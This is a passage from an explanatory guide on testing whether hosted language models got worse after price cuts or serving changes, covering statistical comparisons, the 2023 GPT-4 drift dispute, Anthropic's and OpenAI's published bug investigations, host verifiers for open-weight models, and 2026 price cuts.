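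Subtracting one model's change from the other's assumes that whatever changed in the test affected both models equally. The subtraction also adds noise. If each model's change has a standard error of 1.4 points, as in the earlier 500-question example, the standard error of the difference is √(1.4² + 1.4²) = 2.0 points. The remaining fall of 2 points is therefore one standard error, and its 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 2.

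The best comparison is an open-weight model that the tester runs from a saved copy, with the same version of the serving software each time, because a commercial model might change at any time. But a local model doesn't depend on the provider's API, so it won't show whether a slow connection caused some of the suspect model's failures. A tester who is worried about that can add one or two commercial models.

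Comparison models are most useful for tasks that involve tools, web pages or time limits. A local model with deterministic inference gives the same answers to plain questions every time, so the tester can learn as much by regrading its saved answers as by running it again.

Fronset's *Before Blaming the Model, Check Whether the Whole Task Moved* gives an example from October 2026. On one task, several models' scores fell by exactly 0.07 points, which suggests that something about the task or its grading had changed. The score of Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash fell by 0.13, 0.06 more than the others, and the model also scored lower than before on every other task. Fronset, which sells a service that chooses models using these scores, treats this as a reason to test the model again, not as proof of a regression. The article gives no error margins, so the extra 0.06 may well be noise.

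Subtracting a comparison model's change in score fails when a change in the test affects the models differently. When Cursor restricted its test, Opus 4.8's score fell by 14.1 points and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell by 20.7, from 74.7 to 54.0, though neither model had changed. A tester who used Opus as the comparison would have subtracted 14.1 from 20.7 and reported that Composer had got 6.6 points worse. Anthropic likewise found that memory limits affected some of its models more than others.

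A comparison model is more useful if it scores about the same as the model being tested and works in a similar way. A model that gets 99 percent of the questions right has little room to improve when the test gets easier, so its score can't show how much the change would help a weaker model. Using several comparison models is safer. If their scores all change by about the same amount, it is reasonable to subtract that amount from the change in the tested model's score. Otherwise, the tester should find out what changed in the test and run it again.

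### When users say that the model feels worse

Complaints can increase even if neither the model nor the work has changed. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) report that a common explanation for that year's complaints about GPT-4 was that people notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more.

A customer can test whether the answers got worse or users' expectations rose by showing users pairs of old and new answers to the same requests, in random order and without dates. If users prefer the old answers about half the time, the answers probably haven't got much worse. Ratings from new users also help, because these users have no earlier experience to compare with. If ratings fall only among long-standing users, rising expectations are a plausible cause, as long as both groups send similar requests.

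### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By July 2023, users had been complaining for more than a month that ChatGPT was getting worse, Futurism reported. OpenAI denied that it had degraded GPT-4. Then *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove that it had. The paper compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI offered through its API.

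"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on whether 500 numbers were prime, with instructions to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 821 characters to 4, because the June version skipped the steps and answered only yes or no.

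The researchers also gave the models 50 easy programming problems from the website LeetCode and submitted the answers to its automatic tests. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52 to 10 percent. Confino (2023) reported the prime number result in *Fortune* as a fall from 98 to 2 percent on a simple maths problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the study had been widely misinterpreted. All 500 numbers in the study were prime, so a model would score 100 percent by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which are not prime, and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Even when the March version listed the divisions needed to check a number, it usually didn't carry them out.

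Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the programming result, complaining that the study hadn't checked whether the code was correct. LeetCode's tests did check this, but the June version had put formatting marks around its code, which made even correct code fail. The marks display code neatly in a chat window but stop it from running as a program.

Chen and colleagues then revised the study. With a balanced set of prime and composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, still a large drop but much smaller than the original one. After they removed the extra text around the code, 52 percent of the March version's programs were correct, compared with 70 percent of the June version's. With only 50 problems, the difference is about 1.9 unpaired standard errors, which is weak evidence that the June version was better at programming and no evidence that it was worse.

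The balanced scores suggest that the March version did more than guess. If its score on the primes was still 97.6 percent, it must have got about 70 percent of the composites right. Narayanan and Kapoor's results probably differ because they used harder composites, leaving out every number with a factor below 30. That excludes about 95 percent of the composites in the range. The revised study included numbers such as 16,450 and 9,175, which are easy to rule out as primes because they end in 0 and 5. The March version could apparently recognise many easy composites but not the hard ones.

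Chen and colleagues' strongest remaining evidence is that the June version of GPT-4 had stopped following some instructions. When they asked for code only, it added extra text. They also added a test on counting happy numbers, which eventually reach 1 if you keep replacing the number with the sum of its squared digits. When the prompt asked the model to think step by step, accuracy fell from 83.6 percent in the earlier version to 35.2 percent in the June version. Without that instruction, accuracy rose from 27.0 to 32.0 percent. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had mostly stopped working through the steps when told to.

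Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument also held up. They distinguished a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt, and found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability. In a presentation that October, they said that slightly different prompts were enough to bring out the capability (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). They also reported that Zaharia had confirmed the study was not an accusation that OpenAI had degraded the model on purpose.

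Both sides agreed that such changes could break products built on the API. The June version of GPT-4 was a regression for a company that ran the model's code automatically, until someone added a step to remove the formatting marks, but it may have been an improvement for a person who copied the code out of a chat window.

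## Finding the cause of a confirmed loss

Once a customer has confirmed a loss and ruled out the test itself, the fault could lie in the weights, the serving stack, the settings or the harness. The cause determines who can fix the problem. A customer can override a changed default in a minute, but only the provider can repair a faulty server.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find the layer, the tester runs the same tasks in two ways that differ in a single respect.

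| Contrast | Where a difference points |
|---|---|
| Alias and older snapshot | New weights, or settings that came with the new version |
| Direct API and the provider's app | The harness, or the settings that the app sends |
| One cloud and another | The serving stack |
| Reasoning effort set explicitly and left unset | A changed default |
| Short and long prompts | Truncation, the cache, or separate servers for long prompts |
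| Busy and quiet hours | Routing, batching or time limits under load |
| New session and old session | The harness's handling of memory, or routing that ties a session to one machine |

Comparing the API with the app is a sensible first step, because it separates the harness and its settings from the weights and the serving stack. If only the app got worse, the tester can add its parts to the API calls one by one (the system prompt, then the tools, then the effort setting) until the loss appears. The app may also use more than one model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) relays Reddit complaints that Claude Code handed work to the cheaper model Haiku more often than users expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs.

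Some comparisons show a difference even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a model scored 80 percent on short prompts and 70 percent on long ones before the price cut, and now scores 79 and 60. The gap has grown from 10 points to 19, which suggests a problem with context handling. Without a baseline for both kinds of prompt, the tester would know only that the model does worse on long prompts now.

The tester should alternate between the two versions within the same hour, so that a busy server affects both. To save money, the tester can use only tasks that the model passed before the change and failed afterwards. Both versions get fresh runs on these tasks, so the selection favours neither, although choosing tasks by their results would distort a baseline. The measured difference applies only to the selected tasks. Any contrast that shows a difference needs a second run, because when several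 are tested, one may show a difference by chance.

If none does and the score is still below the baseline, the cause probably affects every request, such as new weights served under the old model name. The statistical identity tests can then help if the tester has answers from before the change.

### How an average hides a fault

Many faults affect only some requests, and the average score falls by the share of affected requests times the loss on each. If affected requests lose 20 points, a fault that affects 16 percent of requests lowers the average by 3.2 points, and one that affects 0.8 percent lowers it by 0.16 points. If 10 percent of all answers switch between right and wrong, a paired test needs about 760 questions to detect the 3.2-point drop and about 306,000 to detect the 0.16-point drop.

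Suppose the 0.8 percent are all the requests from one cloud region. The score within that region falls by 20 points, and asking about 50 questions there before and after the price cut would usually reveal the drop, even if 30 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong. The tester can look for such a group by splitting the results by anything in the log, such as region, prompt length, hour, session age or app version. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue for comparing hosted models by provider, model, task and time together, because averages over tasks or time hide differences. Their data cover price, speed and reliability, not the quality of answers.

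Checking many segments brings more false alarms, so a bad segment is only a lead to test on new answers.

Long tasks partly offset the dilution. If each request has an independent 0.8 percent chance of reaching a faulty server, an agent that makes 100 requests will reach at least one faulty server in 55 percent of its tasks. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared seven hosted DeepSeek services with a trusted reference, measuring how far each service's text deviated from the reference in its most extreme runs. The size of these deviations had little detectable relation to accuracy on single science questions. On Terminal-Bench's agent tasks, however, large deviations coincided with lower pass rates as the tasks exposed the agent to more of the model's output. Seven services are too few to confirm that this pattern holds more widely.

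### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three overlapping bugs in the serving stack.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. The error affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 percent.

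After one message had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so some people had one bad conversation after another while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18 percent. If affected requests scored 20 points lower, a tester who ran the same panel through both services in the worst hour would have expected a fall of 3.2 points on Anthropic's own API and 0.04 on Bedrock. That difference would have been evidence that the serving stack was the cause.

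The second bug, from 25 August, was a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Counting stray characters would have detected the bug much sooner than measuring accuracy, because the normal count is close to zero. Anthropic now checks for them before it deploys new software.

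The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. Before picking each token, the serving software narrows the choice to the most likely ones, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version of this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

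This bug was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company replaced the approximate method, the kind of cost saving that should be harmless, with the exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

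Anthropic says its own tests weren't sensitive enough to catch these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also says that privacy controls kept engineers from reading conversations users had not submitted as feedback, and that complaints contradicted each other because each bug had different symptoms on different hardware. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, which could catch a routing error.

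InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests (tests that check small pieces of code directly). His objection is fair for the compiler bug, because a test that compared the approximate method's choices with the exact ones wouldn't have depended on whether Claude could recover from a bad token.

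### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints rose again in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes to settings and the harness. The company says the API was unaffected.

| Change | Active in 2026 | Contrast that could have isolated it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Effort set to high, and left unset |
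| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | New session, and one resumed after more than an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Same model and task, with and without the instruction |

Anthropic lowered the effort deliberately, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in Claude Code explained the new default, but users soon complained. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. In April it reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

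Claude Code discarded the reasoning because of a change meant to save tokens. After an hour without activity, the provider has usually deleted a conversation's cached results, so the model has to process the whole conversation again at the full input price when the next message arrives. Anthropic wanted to remove old reasoning once, at that point, to shorten the text, but Claude Code removed it again on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and it became forgetful and repetitive.

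Each removal also caused a cache miss, and Anthropic believes these misses are why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. A customer who split the token log by session age might have seen a drop in cached input.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public version didn't see it. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

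The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss. During the investigation, Anthropic used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

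Two of the faults overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. A customer who set the effort back to high on 1 April might have removed the loss in new sessions but not in resumed ones. The contrasts are therefore worth repeating after each repair until the score returns to the baseline.

Stella Laurenzo, an outsider with only logs to work from, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from studying the code first to editing it straight away, with less reasoning. As InfoQ notes, Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim in the audit, but it is consistent with the symptoms. Session files record whatever people were working on, so an audit like this can't fully separate a change in Claude from a change in the tasks.

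### What Anthropic's denials cover

In 2025, Anthropic said that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In 2026, it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Its accounts of the five other faults fit these statements because they describe mistakes, either bugs or a prompt that had passed the company's tests. Outsiders can't check these accounts, but the dates, affected models and mechanisms are specific enough that a false account would be risky.

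The lower default effort is harder to reconcile with the denials. Anthropic knew from its tests that the lower setting would give slightly worse results, and chose it to shorten waits and reduce token use. The model was the same and Claude Code users could raise the setting, so the denials are accurate if "model" means the weights and the API. But Anthropic's deliberate decision gave a weaker product to subscribers who never changed the setting.

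Some users suspected that the real motive was cost. One commenter quoted by InfoQ called latency "a convenient excuse" for trimming idle sessions. Using fewer tokens shortens the user's wait and saves the provider computing power, so the change could serve both purposes. The published evidence is not enough to tell which mattered more. According to Fortune (2026), users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

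### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI received similar complaints about its coding agent Codex after launching the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that a team at OpenAI spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one. The team found several small faults and some changes in how people used the product, but no single large fault.

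To remove differences in setup, the team first moved all of OpenAI's staff to the same setup as customers and deleted more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off. It also upgraded the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it.

OpenAI split its Codex test results by hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines. A statistical analysis of how many users kept using Codex each hour gave this finding some support, and OpenAI took those machines out of service. Conversation length also mattered. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used compaction.

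The team also found a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may pick. The bug could make an answer switch languages mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. OpenAI estimated that it affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions, so even if all of them had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than 0.25 percentage points. A drop that small could easily go unnoticed in a benchmark average, even though the language switch would be hard for a user to miss.

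OpenAI also reported that neither web search nor two months of prompt changes had contributed to a regression. The API had begun adding two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, but OpenAI found that this didn't affect performance. Customers had also connected more tools to Codex, a form of task drift that could make it seem worse. The report gives no scores, so readers can't judge how much worse Codex performed on the older machines or after repeated compactions.

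### Same weights, different hosts

With an open-weight model, a customer can compare companies that host the same weights. *K2 Vendor Verifier*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, does this for Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025. It sends each host 4,000 requests and checks whether the model calls a tool when Moonshot's own API does, and whether the call has the required format. These are some of the results for version K2-0905 on 15 November 2025.

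| Host | Tool calls | Calls in valid format | Agreement on when to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

The agreement score is twice the number of requests on which both services called a tool, divided by the sum of their calls. Nebius scored 50.6 percent. Both services called a tool on about 485 requests, and only Moonshot called one on roughly 790 others. Moonshot's API scored only 84 percent on average when compared with itself, because the model's choices are partly random. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80 percent.

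Four hosts produced calls in a valid format 71 to 73 percent of the time, and SGLang and vLLM scored 73 and 76 percent in the same test. These similar scores suggest a shared software problem more than four separate decisions to save money. Moonshot advised hosts to use correct software versions and to block tokens that would break the format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends versions of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template, the file that turns a conversation and its tool descriptions into the text the model reads.

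Moonshot has since replaced the verifier with a broader one. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that a large share of the odd benchmark scores users had submitted came from wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature. The new verifier checks these settings first, then runs tests that each target a specific kind of fault. For instance, it uses long mathematics answers to find cache bugs and quantization losses that don't show up in short ones.

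More recent comparisons also show large gaps, though not for every model. In August 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compared hosts with its own copy of the official weights. On a test of tool calls, some hosts of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent, while the reference copy scored 37 percent. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 got half the reference score or less on hard reasoning questions because they cut the model off before it had finished. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no significant difference from the reference.

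For GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, the lowest-scoring hosts produced about half as many output tokens as the reference, so a customer might spot the problem in the token counts before running any benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists likely causes for a low score on each test. Failures on tool calls may come from how a host reads tool descriptions, and failures on long documents may come from a shortened context window.

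*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes other failures that look like a less intelligent model. Some hosts returned empty answers or refused requests because of rate limits, and Epoch AI counted these as wrong after three retries. Requests for gpt-oss sent through the gateway OpenRouter reached Amazon Bedrock without the correct reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. A customer who tests a model in its first weeks may therefore be measuring faults that the host will soon fix.

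Even careful hosts can get different accuracy from the same model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Pape and colleagues (2026) that kept the weights, prompts, settings, precision and hardware the same and changed only the serving engine. One reasoning model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics varied by 16.6 points across five engines. Some of the variation came from default settings that a host could correct, and some came from numerical differences. A gap between hosts therefore doesn't show that the worse one is using weights that are cheaper to run.

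### What to send the provider

Good reports from users helped to solve both of Anthropic's cases. In Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident notice from that September, the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs. In 2026, it credited people who had used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. A useful report contains:

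- the exact prompts, settings and tool descriptions, with the model name and the version of the app
- the complete outputs, good and bad, with the date, time and time zone of each
- the request identifier that the API returned with each answer, which lets the provider look up how it handled the request
- how often the problem occurs, such as in 7 of 10 attempts, since an engineer who tries the prompt once may see it work
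- the contrast that isolates the fault, with the results on both sides

For the 2026 caching bug, a customer might have reported that on 2 April, with the same app version and effort setting, Claude solved 31 of 40 tasks in new sessions but only 19 of the same 40 in sessions resumed after 65 minutes. Engineers would have known from that difference to check the code that handles idle sessions, whereas a complaint that "Claude has got worse since March" could have had any of several causes.

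Before reporting the problem, the customer should remove personal data and passwords from the prompt and check that the problem still occurs. If the requests went through another company's cloud or gateway, the customer should also send the report to that company, because the model's developer may have no record of the requests.

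## What tests found after the price cuts of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices repeatedly in the second half of 2026, sometimes by lowering the price of an existing model and sometimes by releasing a cheaper successor. The table lists the main cuts, with prices in dollars per million tokens of input, cached input and output. The November prices come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the rest come from Woolf.

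| Date in 2026 | Model | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 0.10 / 6 | 0.20 / 0.02 / 1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 / 0.50 / 30 | 4 / 0.40 / 20 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1, successor to Fable 5 | 10 / 1 / 50 | 10 / 0.25 / 50 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, successor to GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 / 0.40 / 20 | 2 / 0.20 / 10 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, successor to GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 / 0.02 / 1.20 | 0.10 / 0.01 / 0.50 |
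| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, successor to Opus 5 | 5 / 0.50 / 25 | 4 / 0.20 / 20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol, successor to GPT-6 Sol | 2 / 0.20 / 10 | 2 / 0.10 / 10 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, successor to GPT-6 Astra | 10 / 1 / 50 | 8 / 0.40 / 40 |

The size of a price cut depends on which earlier price is used for comparison. GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its August discount. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's June prices, it cost 60 percent less for input and 67 percent less for output. Woolf also cites data from Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many companies' models. The cost per token on the gateway fell to 43.3 percent of its April level, although customers' total spending rose.

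### The same model at a lower price

In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 percent, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. It attributed the cut to more efficient serving and called o3 the "same exact model". ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark of visual puzzles, then retested o3 and found no difference from its earlier results.

ARC Prize had a baseline because it had tested o3 when the model was released. On the first version of its benchmark, o3 scored 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium, according to The Decoder. The smaller model o4-mini scored 21 and 42 percent. If OpenAI had secretly replaced o3 with something like o4-mini, the score would have fallen by 20 points at low effort and 11 at medium.

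ARC Prize uses a set of 100 tasks for its leaderboard. If it ran that set once before the cut and once after, and 15 tasks switched between right and wrong, the minimum detectable effect would be about 11 points. A retest of that size is good evidence against a swap for a much weaker model, but it would usually miss a loss of 3 or 4 points, which quantizing the weights might cause.

The choice of baseline also matters. The o3 that OpenAI released scored 53 percent both before and after the price cut. An early version called o3-preview, which was a different model, scored 76 percent with its lower computing allowance when ARC Prize tested it in December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. Comparing that score with the repriced o3's would wrongly suggest that the price cut caused a 23-point drop.

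It is still unclear whether GPT-5.6 Luna got worse after its 80 percent price cut, which OpenAI also attributed to cheaper serving. On 17 July, 13 days before the cut, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Luna 51 points on its Intelligence Index, an average over many benchmarks, at a cost of 21 cents per task. That result could serve as a baseline.

A later score from the same index can't show whether Luna got worse after its price was cut, because the firm keeps revising the benchmarks in the index. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 59 in July, 61 on 3 September and 47 on 22 September. Someone would have to rerun the July benchmarks on the repriced Luna, grade them the same way, and compare the answers with July's question by question.

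All three of Luna's rates fell by exactly 80 percent, so a task that cost 21 cents in July should cost 4.2 cents in that rerun if Luna uses the same number of tokens. A clearly different cost would mean that Luna was writing more or less than before, or that the cache was working differently.

The tester would also have to check which version of Luna they were testing. On 6 August, OpenAI released updated GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT, while Luna users in Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July version (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026)). New weights are therefore unlikely to explain any loss of quality those users noticed in the first week after the price cut, though a change to the serving stack might.

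DeepSeek's V4-Pro is another open case. In May 2026, DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount on the model permanent. It didn't disclose whether a larger supply of Huawei's chips had made this possible, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). Customers were already paying the lower price by then, so a before-and-after comparison should use the date the discount began rather than the date of the May announcement.

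The comparison also has to stop in mid-August, when DeepSeek released the official V4-Pro under the same name. DeepSeek said the new version had major upgrades for agents and a choice of three levels of reasoning effort. Comparing April with September would measure these changes along with any effect of the discount.

### GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and a spokesperson told Franzen that their low prices were permanent. OpenAI said that both models were better than the ones they replaced. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reported independent launch-day scores from Artificial Analysis, which gave GPT-6 Sol 48 points on its Intelligence Index, against 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on the firm's Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside coding tools, GPT-6 Luna scored two points below GPT-5.6 Luna.

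A one-point lead on the Intelligence Index is too small to show that GPT-6 Sol was better. The scores are rounded, so the real gap could be between almost nothing and nearly two points, and the choice of benchmarks can change it by much more. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By 29 September, after revisions to the index, Astra was six points ahead.

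GPT-6 Sol was probably worse at coding than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. On 3 September, Astra scored 67 on the Coding Agent Index, two points above GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, which therefore scored about 65. On 29 September, GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort was two points below Astra and three points above GPT-6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). If Astra's score hadn't changed in between, GPT-6 Sol scored about 62, three points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

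That estimate assumes the firm didn't revise the coding index during those four weeks, and three points isn't a large gap on this index. GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points higher at its second-highest effort setting than at its highest, so a tester who picked the wrong setting could measure an apparent loss of the same size. Still, both GPT-6 models seem to have dropped on the index, which fits Woolf's verdict that GPT-6 Sol was "a dud".

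OpenAI, however, reported that GPT-6 Sol did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCode, a benchmark of real programming tasks, and made about half as many factual mistakes on an internal test (*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*, 2026).

OpenAI built the internal test from conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrote many of the flagged answers, the test consists largely of questions that model handled poorly, and a successor of equal quality would score higher on it. The FrontierCode result doesn't have this problem. GPT-6 Sol may well have improved at some kinds of coding and got worse at others.

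The image bug that both models had at launch may also have lowered some of their early scores.

The token price fell by 50 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, and the cost per task on the Intelligence Index fell by 47 percent, from $1.99 to $1.05. Customers whose tasks GPT-6 Sol handled as well as its predecessor saved money without losing quality.

OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as nearly matching Astra in coding, computer use and professional work. GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as GPT-6 Sol for input and output, and half as much for cached input. Artificial Analysis scored it four points higher than GPT-6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and 12 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The hallucination rate on the firm's knowledge test fell from 60 to 54 percent, which is still high. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 10 to 30 percent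 more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol but cost only 72 cents per task.

It is hard to blame GPT-6 Sol's weakness on its price, because a week later OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a clearly better model, for slightly less. OpenAI may have lost money on one or both models, but in that case the low price didn't come from a saving that made the model worse.

### Cheaper successors that scored higher

Claude Opus 5.5 came out on the same day as GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic priced it 20 percent below Opus 5 for input and output and 60 percent below for cached input, citing lower serving costs. Woolf estimates that these cuts make it 40 to 60 percent cheaper to use, and considers it better than Fable 5.1, which costs two and a half times as much for input and output.

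On 27 October, Opus 5.5 scored 58 on a new version of the Intelligence Index, the highest of any model and one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis (2026)). A direct comparison with Opus 5 would be better evidence, but LiveNerf's positive control was too small to distinguish the two models on accuracy. Opus 5.5 is probably stronger than Opus 5, but the evidence is mainly its rank among other companies' models.

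Fable 5.1 scored 70 on the Coding Agent Index in early September, compared with about 67 for Fable 5. Woolf reports that Anthropic's benchmarks showed an improvement in every area. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November at a price 20 percent lower than GPT-6 Astra's, gained five points on the Intelligence Index. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points, and its price did not change.

A change of about one point on this index can be noise. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on 27 October and 59 on 17 November. A five-point gain is much more likely to be real, but the index is an average, so the model may still have got worse at a particular customer's task.

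### DeepSeek's cancelled redirection

On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro. From 14 September, it would send every request for `deepseek-v4-pro` to the new V4.1-Flash and charge that model's lower price, until it released a V4.1-Pro. This would have been a clear case of cutting a price by serving a different model under the old name.

The planned redirection of V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash didn't happen. DeepSeek changed its plan before the deadline, according to Yotta Labs (2026), and Franzen's price table from 22 September still lists V4-Pro separately, with an output price more than three times that of V4.1-Flash. If a customer saw V4-Pro get worse in late September, the redirection therefore wasn't the cause, although someone who had read only the original notice would probably think it was.

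The plan would have cut the price of output tokens at peak hours by 70 percent and the price of cached input by 87 percent. At peak hours, V4-Pro cost 27 yuan per million output tokens (Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026)), while V4.1-Flash cost 8 yuan, twice the off-peak price given in TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026).

But DeepSeek had raised V4-Pro's prices only a month earlier. Before that, output had cost 6 yuan at any hour, so a customer from July would have ended up with the Flash model and paid a third more for output at peak hours.

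DeepSeek gave two reasons for the switch. The first was that V4.1-Flash is cheaper to run. It has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, and its KV cache takes up a quarter as much GPU memory as the previous generation's. The second was that tests by "multiple parties" had put V4.1-Flash ahead of V4-Pro on performance, cost, speed and total running time. DeepSeek didn't name the parties or give their scores in the notice.

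Artificial Analysis's October ranking lends the claim some support. Among models with public weights, which include V4-Pro, V4.1-Flash was one of the two leaders. But the firm tested the updated version from 17 October, and the September build that customers would have received may have been weaker.

Some customers objected without disputing that V4.1-Flash was better on average. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) relays two complaints from the forum Hacker News. One person had checked a whole workflow on V4-Pro and didn't want to start testing V4.1-Flash in production. Another runs educational software and has to review its content for safety again whenever the model changes, because each model follows the safety instructions a little differently.

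These are reasonable complaints. A redirection like this can make results worse for a particular customer even if the new model scores higher on every benchmark, and the customer has to do the work of finding out.

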